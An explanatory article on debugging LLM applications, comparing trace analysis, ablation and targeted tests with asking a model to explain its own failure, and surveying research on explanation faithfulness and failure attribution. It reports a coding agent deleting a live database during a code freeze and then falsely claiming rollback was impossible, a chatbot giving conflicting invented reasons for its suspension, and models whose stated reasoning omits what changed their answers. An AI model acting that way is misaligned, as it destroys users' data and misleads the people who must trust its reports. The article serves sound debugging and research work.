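# Finding why an LLM application failed: trace analysis, ablation and targeted tests compared with asking the model

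## What a trace is and what it means to ask a model why it failed

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random choice, called sampling, is the main reason the same request can produce different answers on different runs.

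An LLM application is a product built on a language model, such as a support chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that answers the telephone. A conventional program that crashes usually leaves an error message and a line number, but when an LLM application gives a customer the wrong refund policy, its fluent text doesn't show which instruction, document or line of code caused the mistake. Many developers respond by asking the model why it did what it did. The model will almost always give an answer, but that answer may not name the real cause.

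### The parts of an application and the record of a run

The model receives one long text, and the user writes only some of it. The text opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, and the user's messages follow. Many applications also add retrieved text, which is documents fetched from a database. The developer can also offer the model tools, such as an address search or a command to hang up. To use a tool, the model outputs a request with the tool's name and arguments. The application's code, not the model, then runs the function and sends the result back in a further request, as OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, so a badly worded description can mislead a model just as a badly worded instruction can.

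The code around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and points out that evaluating an agent (a model that acts over several turns with tools) means evaluating the harness and the model together. A failure can start in either. For example, the harness may cut off a long document or pass on an outdated tool result, and the model's output will then look like a reasoning error.

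A trace is the full record of one run: every prompt, model output, tool call, tool result and setting, in order. Published definitions vary a little. Anthropic's covers the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results of a single attempt at a task. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, include everything from the user's first query to the final response, including retrieved documents. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. None of the three lists settings, such as the model version or the amount of reasoning the developer allows, but they still belong in the record because re-running a request under different settings is a different experiment.

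### A voice agent that hung up on callers

In *Just ask the model why*, Lai describes a failure at HOAi, whose voice agent takes calls for managers of homeowners' associations. When a caller gave an address, the agent would look it up and ask "What can I help you with today?" The caller would say "Thank you", and the agent would wish them a good day and end the call before they could say why they had called.

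The agent ran on GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. According to OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-5.4*, the model accepts text and images but not audio, so another component must have turned the caller's speech into text first. OpenAI's *Voice agents* calls this arrangement a chained pipeline, which runs speech-to-text, then the agent, then text-to-speech. The table shows one such call as a trace. The order of events comes from Lai, but the speech-to-text stage and the form of the address look-up are inferences.

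| Event in the run | In the model's input when it called endCall? |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the system prompt, with its rule on ending calls, and the tool definitions | Yes |
| The caller speaks an address | The words, but no audio, pauses or tone |
| The model requests an address look-up and the harness runs it | The request and the result, but not the code behind them |
| The agent asks what it can help with | The words, but not whether the caller heard them |
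| The caller thanks the agent | The words that speech-to-text produced |
| The model outputs a farewell and an endCall request together | This is the output to explain |
| The harness speaks the farewell and disconnects | No, this came afterwards |

HOAi logs its LLM calls, so Lai could pull the whole session with a database query and read through the responses to the one that called endCall. Lai copied the full request that produced it (system prompt, conversation so far, tool definitions) into OpenAI's playground, a web page for sending requests by hand, and set the model and reasoning effort to match production. The failure recurred. The model said goodbye to the caller, "Dana", through a tool named ask, and called endCall in parallel.

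Then Lai typed "Why did you end the call?" The model replied that it had taken "Thank you" as a sign that the caller had finished, and it cited a rule in the system prompt to end the call when the caller says thanks. It added that the caller's reason for ringing had not been dealt with and that it should have asked a follow-up question. Lai then asked, "What would you change in the prompt to prevent this?" The model pointed to a sentence that tells the agent to sign off and call endCall when the caller says goodbye, says "that's all", or "thanks you and has no more questions".

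Lai's fix was to add a rule saying that a thank-you alone does not mean the call is over, and that the agent must not hang up unless the caller clearly indicates being finished. Lai reports one run of the same request with the rule in place, in which the agent stayed on the line, offered to make sure it had dealt with the caller's question, and asked "Is that resolved for you?"

Much of this is good practice, and far better than the habit Lai criticises, which is to rewrite the prompt on a guess and redeploy. Lai found the exact turn, worked from the complete request instead of a summary, matched the production settings, reproduced the failure before changing anything and re-ran the same request afterwards. Several things remained untested:

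- Nobody measured how often the agent hung up. Lai reports one playground run before the change and one after. If the change did nothing and the agent hangs up in a share *p* of runs, a hang-up followed by a normal reply still turns up with probability *p*(1 − *p*). For an illustrative *p* of 70%, that is 21%.
- Lai did not take out the blamed sentence and run the request again, a test known as ablation. The new rule forbids hanging up after a bare thank-you, and a prohibition like that could work whatever had caused the hang-up.
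- The settings stayed as they were. HOAi ran the model with reasoning effort "none". OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists voice among the common uses of that setting, but for the later GPT-5.5 it recommends trying "low" first. OpenAI also offers a switch that limits the model to one tool call per turn, and with it on, the farewell and the hang-up could not have arrived together.
- "Thank you" is an odd reply to "What can I help you with today?" Perhaps the caller was thanking the agent for the look-up and spoke before the question was over, or perhaps speech-to-text lost the rest of the sentence. A text log cannot settle this, which is one reason why OpenAI advises developers to save the audio and the events of a call.
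- Lai reports no test on callers who really had finished. The new rule may keep some of them on the line.

The sentence in the prompt requires two things, thanks and no further questions, but the model's answer mentioned only the thanks. Lai notices this and concludes that the model was not parsing the condition carefully when it hung up. It is just as possible that the answer misdescribes the rule after the fact. Either way, the case fits poorly with the post's general lesson that the model usually "did exactly what the prompt told it to do", since this prompt told the agent to hang up only when the caller had no more questions.

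Lai's second question narrowed the search further, because a model asked what to change in the prompt will name something in the prompt, not the reasoning setting or the speech recognition. The repaired reply is also not quite right, because the agent asks whether a question is resolved when the caller never got to ask it. The agent no longer hangs up, at least in that run, but it still seems to be treating the call as nearly over.

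### Three ways of asking

A self-diagnosis is a model's answer when asked why it, or the system it is part of, failed. Developers ask for one in three settings.

Lai asked the same model in the same session, but GPT-5.4 had no memory of hanging up. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and a conversation continues only because the earlier messages are sent again with the new one. The model therefore received a text in which an agent hung up, followed by a question. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this could in principle contain the real grounds for an action. OpenAI generally discards those reasoning tokens between turns of a conversation, though it advises developers to pass them back around tool calls. HOAi had set reasoning effort to "none", so the model wrote no such reasoning, and it produced the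 explanation that it had taken "Thank you" for a sign-off only when Lai asked for one.

A developer can also paste the log into a new conversation with the same model. The failing turn then appears in a document to analyse rather than as the model's own earlier message. The developer also chooses what the log includes, and leaving out the tool definitions hides one possible cause of the failure.

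The developer can also give the trace to a judge model, a different model that grades or labels the first one's output. HOAi seems to have started doing something like this. The team turned Lai's procedure into a skill (a reusable set of instructions) for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that colleagues can use it to diagnose a session. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so unless the skill sends the question back to GPT-5.4, the diagnosis now comes from a model that never handled the call. Lai argues that the failing model makes a good debugger because it can read its own context, but any model with the log can read that context too.

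In each setting, a model generates the answer as new text from what is in its context. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and had it reply "DONE". When they later asked for the choice, the answers spread across all ten options. Every run had the same transcript up to that point, and hence the same internal state, so there was no stored choice to report. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability. The model's explanations also depended on which option it had named, and they matched a prior reason only where the researchers had supplied one in the text.

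Models will even explain words they did not write. For *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers covertly replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, was saying how many days there are in a week when "rowboat" appeared in its answer. It then apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!" In this fluent explanation, the model took responsibility for the word and described an intention it never had.

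The failing model may still have some advantage over an outside reader. When it processes the same text again, it recomputes the same internal values, and its answer might draw on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that, under the right questioning, a model can report things about its own computation that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. The evidence conflicts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which two small models were trained on data about themselves and about each other, and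 neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Even if the advantage is real, a given explanation can still be wrong, and published measurements of accuracy are well below perfect.

### What counts as a cause

Judging whether an explanation of a failure is correct requires a definition of a cause. In debugging, a cause is a factor that changes the failure rate when it alone is changed. The failure rate is the share of repeated runs of the same request that show the failure. If the rate is *p*₀ for the original request and *p*₁ after the change, the effect of the factor is *p*₁ − *p*₀. The definition uses rates because sampling can make a request fail only some of the time, so a single successful run proves little.

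Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline on this idea. In one case, they had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 runs, its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. The pipeline then renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, and the mistake appeared in only one of 30 new answers. The names were therefore a cause of the mistake, with an effect of about 83 percentage points. Showing this required no assumptions about what happened inside the model.

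In another of their cases, closer to HOAi's, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The pipeline traced this to a rule in the system prompt that required a response with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

A failure can have several causes in this sense. If repeated runs confirmed Lai's result, the absence of a rule about thank-yous would be one cause, because adding the rule changed the failure rate. The blamed sentence and the reasoning setting might each be another cause or have no effect. Which cause a developer should fix is a separate question that depends on how much work each change would take and what else it would affect.

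A developer investigates a failure in roughly this order. They first save the full trace and re-run the failing request often enough to estimate its failure rate. They then read a sample of traces, write free notes on what went wrong in each (open coding), and group the notes into failure modes, which are named, recurring kinds of failure that can be counted (axial coding). Husain and Shankar advise against looking for root causes until this is done and the team knows which problems it wants to fix. For those problems, the developer lists suspected causes, which can include some from the model's self-diagnosis, and tests each one. They can remove a part of the prompt (ablation), try an input that differs from the failing one only in the suspected respect (a counterfactual input), or restore a recorded run at a chosen step and continue from there (replay). After the fix, they use a targeted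 eval, a repeatable test for that one failure mode, to check whether the failure is gone and whether a later change brings it back.

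## How often a model's account of a failure is right

A model diagnosing its own failure uses two skills, which researchers have mostly measured separately. One is explaining its own behaviour by naming what in the input led to its answer. The other is reading the log of a failed run and finding the step where it went wrong. A model can attempt this even for a run it took no part in. Scores on both skills range from very poor to respectable, and much of the spread comes from how researchers defined a right answer.

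### Asking what would have changed the answer

Lai asked GPT-5.4 what to change in the prompt to stop it hanging up. Answering that requires a counterfactual, an input close to the real one on which the model would have acted differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can supply such inputs for their own decisions.

The researchers used small prediction tasks, with two to four features each, so that they could check every answer. In one, the model uses a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether the price is above $1.5 million. In the other two, it uses age and education to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict heart disease. Each dataset contains every combination of its feature values, between 1,600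 and 1,936 cases in all. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly which inputs change its answer. Then, for each case, they asked the model to edit the input so that it would have predicted the opposite.

An edit is valid if the model really does change its answer when it sees the edited input in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. The researchers measured size with Gower's distance *d*, which takes the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. If *z* is the original input, *z′* the model's edit and *z\** the nearest input on which the model's answer flips, the excess distance is

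*d*(*z*, *z′*) − *d*(*z*, *z\**).

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 would mean overshooting by the whole width of the dataset.

Seven models took the test, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, most edits were valid, including all of o3's, but they were far larger than needed. On average o3 overshot by 0.16 on the income task, 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. That edit flips the prediction but doesn't show where the decision boundary is. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest that would work.

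When the researchers then asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often made edits too small to be valid. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's edits were right, though those were now very close to the boundary, within 0.02 on average. Exact hits rose to 14.9%, but no model got above 32% on any task.

Shifts in a model's boundary from run to run do not seem to explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The weaker models struggled to work out the distances, but the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four options at least 98% of the time, so this difficulty is unlikely to explain their failures. The remaining explanation is that models do not predict their own answers well. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B described the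 classifier as an external system it could not query, and never tried to predict its own answer. When the researchers told it to do so, validity went from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that training is the reason, since it rewards knowledge of the world but never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

The models are from 2024 and 2025, and a table of house sizes is very different from a system prompt. Still, both kinds of error have counterparts in debugging. A model asked for a fix may propose a change as sweeping as Lai's new rule, which could work whatever the cause of the failure was. A model asked for the smallest change in wording may propose one that has no effect.

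### Whether the stated reasoning mentions the real cause

An easier test checks only whether a model's reasoning mentions a cause that researchers planted. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one of the options. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this kind of design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Models followed a suggestion from a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, but their step-by-step reasoning mentioned neither. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of hint and models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint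 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends that test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young put the same six kinds of hint into 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. So the very low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model, and a developer can't assume that a bigger model gives a more faithful account.

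The rates also depend on the classifier used to measure them. Young ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appeal to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance.

Young also found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that hidden reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so a keyword is more likely to appear in it. Either way, a developer who has only the answer text has the worse record. HOAi had only the answers because it had turned reasoning off.

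Young cites tests of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is encouraging for debugging, because a cue that causes a failure is harmful by definition. But the tests covered one model and one kind of puzzle, and an account that mentions a planted hint can still be wrong about everything else that affected the answer.

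### Whether a model has any access to its own workings

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models are unable in principle to explain their own outputs. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model generates the explanation in a new run, one token at a time, just as it generated the output. A true explanation of the mechanism must draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the internal values it computes while processing text). If the model cannot access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", a text that has the form of an explanation but stands outside the thing it explains.

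The argument depends on its conditional premise. A model cannot look up its training data or parameters, but it recomputes its activations when it rereads the conversation and can draw on them in its answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

Lindsey ran such experiments at Anthropic for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations mid-conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it, and the model tended to call the word an accident. When Lindsey also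 injected the word's concept into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its answer seems to have depended partly on its earlier internal state, which the impossibility argument does not allow for.

This is weak evidence that asking the model will help someone fix a bug. The model missed the injected signal four times out of five, even though the signal was strong and artificial. In the "rowboat" experiment, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a word that researchers had inserted into its answer, and showed no sign of such a check. The two 2026 studies of privileged access, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and the one by Karvonen and colleagues, give conflicting evidence. Sarkar's claim is too strong as a statement of what is possible, but it still looks about right as advice on how far to trust an unchecked explanation.

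Sarkar doesn't want people to stop asking models for explanations, either. These explanations can help a user think through the arguments for and against an output, as long as the interface doesn't present them as reports on how the model works.

### Finding the failing step in a log

A model that reads a log needs no access to its own workings, so the doubts about introspection don't apply. The standard test of this skill is Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents pass work to each other. Expert annotators labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this target as

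*t\** = min { *t* : correcting the action at step *t* and re-running from there makes the task succeed }.

The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose repair would have saved the run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which agents had to count the films that appear on two rankings. One agent fetched a correct table at step 12. At step 16, the decisive step, another agent compared the rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six.

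The benchmark came with three ways of putting the question to a judge model:

- All-at-Once gives the judge the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-Step reveals the log one step at a time and asks at each whether the decisive mistake has just happened.
- Binary Search asks which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step is left.

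The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent commercial models directly, with these results:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
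| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The long-log scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 runs. A single run would then move a score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models means little. The drop in step accuracy from short logs to long ones is more reliable, since it appears in all five models. Agent accuracy, however, is higher on the long logs for four of the five.

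How the model is asked matters about as much as which model is asked. Deng and colleagues ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 runs. All-at-Once found the exact step in 15% to 18% of them, and Binary Search in 32% to 38%. All-at-Once came within three steps of the right one 61% to 73% of the time, so a developer who starts reading at the step it names will often be close to the right one. DeFA, the researchers' own method, has the model map which steps used which earlier results, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It found the exact step in 49% to 53% of runs.

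The misses happen partly because the cause of a failure often looks less alarming than its consequences. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong*, call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's later attempts to recover also went wrong. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the more obvious errors near the end.

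Zheng and colleagues suggest that small models also have more information than their answers show. Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, but a simple classifier trained on the model's activations identified it in 48%. They describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it says, but "knows" may be too strong, because the classifier learned from labelled examples which steps annotators tend to blame. It could do that partly from surface features, without anything like a diagnosis.

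### Scores on planted errors

Surface features are a concern on the largest benchmark of this kind, *Who&When Pro* (2026). Liu, Xi and colleagues built it by replaying successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injecting an error there and letting the run go on to fail. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step was known. Scores on this benchmark are much higher. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues' three models found the exact step 64% to 72% of the time with the three simple methods and 76% to 80% with DeFA.

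The same models were far worse at naming the kind of error, such as a hallucination or a wrong tool parameter. The simple methods got this right in 24% to 28% of the runs and DeFA in 34% to 41%. Some of the gap may come from overlapping categories. But the kind of error is closer to what a developer means by "why" than the step is, and models misidentify it most of the time, even when the error was planted deliberately.

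Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether finding a planted error requires diagnosis. One part of Who&When Pro consists of 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, though an earlier step recorded that the book was not there. A reader has to compare the two steps to see the mistake. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that is given the words of only one step at a time, so it cannot compare steps. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs, because the injected errors are worded a little differently from ordinary steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 picked the faulty step in between 56% and 59% of the runs.

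The general-purpose models apparently did not rely on the most obvious clue, which is that the agent's recorded reasoning stops right after the injected error. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points on the runs with added reasoning. A team choosing a specialised failure-attribution model should therefore check how it performs on failures that occurred naturally.

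Few figures exist for failures that agents produced on their own. AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, includes 55 of them. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 30 of the 55 (54.5%).

### Disputed labels

All these scores are calculated as if the label were correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the main flaw in the field. The researchers gave 289 logs to three experts, who marked every step they thought had led to the failure, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Often their differing choices were all defensible. For instance, one analyst may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks they could start by writing code, so the two blame different steps.

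If a log has two equally defensible answers and the benchmark accepts only one, a perfect judge will score 50% on such logs. In and colleagues sampled models several times and found that the spread of answers matched the experts' fairly well. They conclude that the models' poor reputation comes from the benchmarks rather than a lack of ability.

This is probably half right. Single labels do understate what models can do, but a model can more easily match at least one expert when a test allows more experts and samples, and people who read the same log can all draw the same wrong conclusion from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object, more basically, that nobody can tell a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure by reading a finished transcript. They point to MAST, a well-known catalogue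 of multi-agent failures, which notes that one of its failure types, poor verification, is also common in successful runs. The definition of the decisive step involves correcting that step and re-running the agent, but Who&When's judges only read the transcript. *AgenTracer* and DoVer are among the methods that do re-run the agent.

Researchers also define the agent responsible for a failure in different ways. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they blame the fact-checking agent, because the run could still have been saved at that point. Someone looking for the first mistake would blame the first agent. Both answers could be useful, since a developer might fix either agent, but a benchmark will count one of them as wrong.

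Agreement is much higher when the question is coarser. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that sorts coding agents' failures into categories, including defects in the task itself. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the categories, with a kappa of 0.929 (1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). GPT-5.2 Codex came close, with a kappa of 0.833, when it could run code and tests in a sandbox. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. Running code helped some models more than others, so the coarser question may explain the good result as much as the extra tools do.

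### When people took a chatbot's word about itself

In the best-known early case, from 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. As Sarkar recounts, one of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it was in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have shown whether the case existed.

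Two incidents in 2025 involved actual failures. In July, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin asked it what had happened and posted the replies on X. The agent said that it had panicked, and that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

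Nobody could use a log to confirm or refute the claim that the agent "panicked", which is a word people use in confessions. The statement about the rollback was a factual claim about Replit's platform, and it was false. Lemkin could have lost the data by believing it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change addressed a cause missing from the explanation of panic, which is that an agent doing development work could write to the live database.

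The other incident came in August, when X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Users afterward asked Grok why. In some replies it said that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In others it cited a technical error or a breach of the rules on hateful conduct. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know the reason. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, so his statement doesn't settle what happened. But the decision was made in X's moderation system, and there is no sign that Grok had access to its records. Grok's explanations most likely came from what users and news stories were already suggesting.

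### What a model can read off a trace

Lemkin's rollback and Grok's suspension both concerned systems outside the model, which a model can describe only as accurately as its input does. Chen and colleagues measured how much the input matters in ordinary debugging. Their judge found the right step 30% of the time when it had the full record of a run. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the system's configuration and design documents were also missing. They also reviewed the 184 Who&When runs, which record only what the agents wrote, and judged that at least 21% don't contain enough information for a reliable answer. Some of the low scores on that benchmark are therefore due to missing information in the logs.

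Models do best when the mistake is in the text and another part of the text contradicts it, as with the missing book or the film left out of the count. Even then, it matters where the text appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them word for word as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. This is a reason to paste a log into a new conversation instead of asking the model about its own last message.

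It is harder to tell how much weight the model gave to a particular sentence, because the trace contains the sentence but not its weight. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the models were given every feature of the house and still could not tell how much of it they would have to change. Similarly, in HOAi's case, any model can find the rule about callers who say thanks and identify it as a possible explanation for the hang-up. But whether GPT-5.4 would have stayed on the line without that rule depends on computation that the log doesn't record, so GPT-5.4's own answer is closer to a guess than a reading of the log. If speech-to-text dropped the second half of the caller's sentence, the log doesn't show that either, so no model could find it there.

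## Recording the failure and measuring how often it recurs

Lai could re-run HOAi's hang-up because the company had saved the full request behind it. A developer who has only the conversation has to rebuild the rest of the request from memory, and if the re-run gives a different result, that may be because the rebuilt request doesn't match the original. Developers therefore need to save enough to send the same request again, then send it enough times to estimate how often it fails.

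### What to save

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace the points at which two runs of an agent can diverge. They advise developers to log the whole path from the constructed input to the tool results, retries and guardrail decisions, since the final answer often hides where the variation came in. Later tests need the following:

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
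| The exact request, as the harness sent it | The developer rebuilds it from templates and may test text the model never received |
| Prompt version | Nobody can check whether the failures began with a prompt change |
| Tool definitions | A misleading tool description escapes suspicion, and the model can't call the missing tool in a re-run |
| Tool results | The re-run fetches live data, which may have changed |
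| Full text of retrieved documents | Someone may have edited the document or rebuilt the search index since |
| Model version, as given in the response | The re-run may go to a newer model under the same name |
| Reasoning effort | The re-run uses a default that may differ from the original setting |
| Sampling settings | The re-run has different token probabilities, so its failure rate isn't comparable |
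| Any text the harness trimmed or summarised, in its original form | A fact that the harness cut looks like one the model ignored |
| The raw output, and any parsing, retries or blocked actions | A parsing bug looks like the model's decision |

The exact request already contains several of the other items as text, so it is enough to re-run a single call, but it isn't always enough to find the cause. For example, the request includes the summary the model received but not the sentence the summary left out.

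Settings left at their defaults also belong in the record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2. The request succeeds on both, so a log of only what the developer typed would not show the difference.

### What standard logging leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for most of what the table lists, including separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response. By default, the logging code is supposed to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are large and often sensitive. A team that keeps the defaults will have model names and token counts but won't be able to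 re-run a request.

Developers must also opt in to recording tool definitions, tool results and retrieved documents. Even then, the logging code may shorten long messages, and a document's entry can omit the text and give only an identifier and a relevance score. The conventions have no field for reasoning effort, although Traceloop, which makes monitoring software, adds one for OpenAI models. The conventions are still in development, so all of this may change.

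Sometimes the content is recorded in an unexpected place. Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* describes a chatbot whose traces had empty input and output fields at the top level, while the text was in the record of the individual model call. Comparing input token counts is a quick way to check that a saved request is complete. If re-running it on the same model uses fewer input tokens than the original call, something is probably missing.

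Privacy is a good reason not to log everything in one place. A call to HOAi, for example, contains a name and a home address. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the trace. Strict controls can also make failures harder to reproduce. When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

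A team can replace names and addresses in the failing input with invented ones, but the edited input may fail at a different rate. If it fails about as often as the original, the team can use it for further tests and delete the original sooner. If only the original fails, the replaced details may be part of the cause.

### Reasoning that the provider hides

A complete log of a reasoning model may still lack the reasoning. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, explains that Anthropic's API never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models they have to ask for it, or the text field is empty. The summary may offer useful leads, but someone reading a trace should treat it as a second model's account of Claude's reasoning. Asking Claude to print its reasoning in the answer may not work, because several recent models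 can refuse such requests.

The API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the harness sends back with later messages so the model can continue from them. A saved request should include these blocks unchanged. For Claude Fable 5.2, they work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If a developer re-runs the request from an unrelated test account, the API removes the blocks and the request still succeeds, so the model answers without the reasoning it had the first time.

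Editing a request can make the API reject it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that compares the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with those that produced each thinking block. If they differ, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected blocks. The check is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning, and it covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 but only accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. An unchanged request passes, but a test that removes a sentence from the system prompt mid-conversation doesn't. A developer who drops the blocks for that test should also drop them from the unedited request, so that the sentence is the only difference between the two.

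### Why the same request gives different outputs

Most of the variation comes from sampling. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

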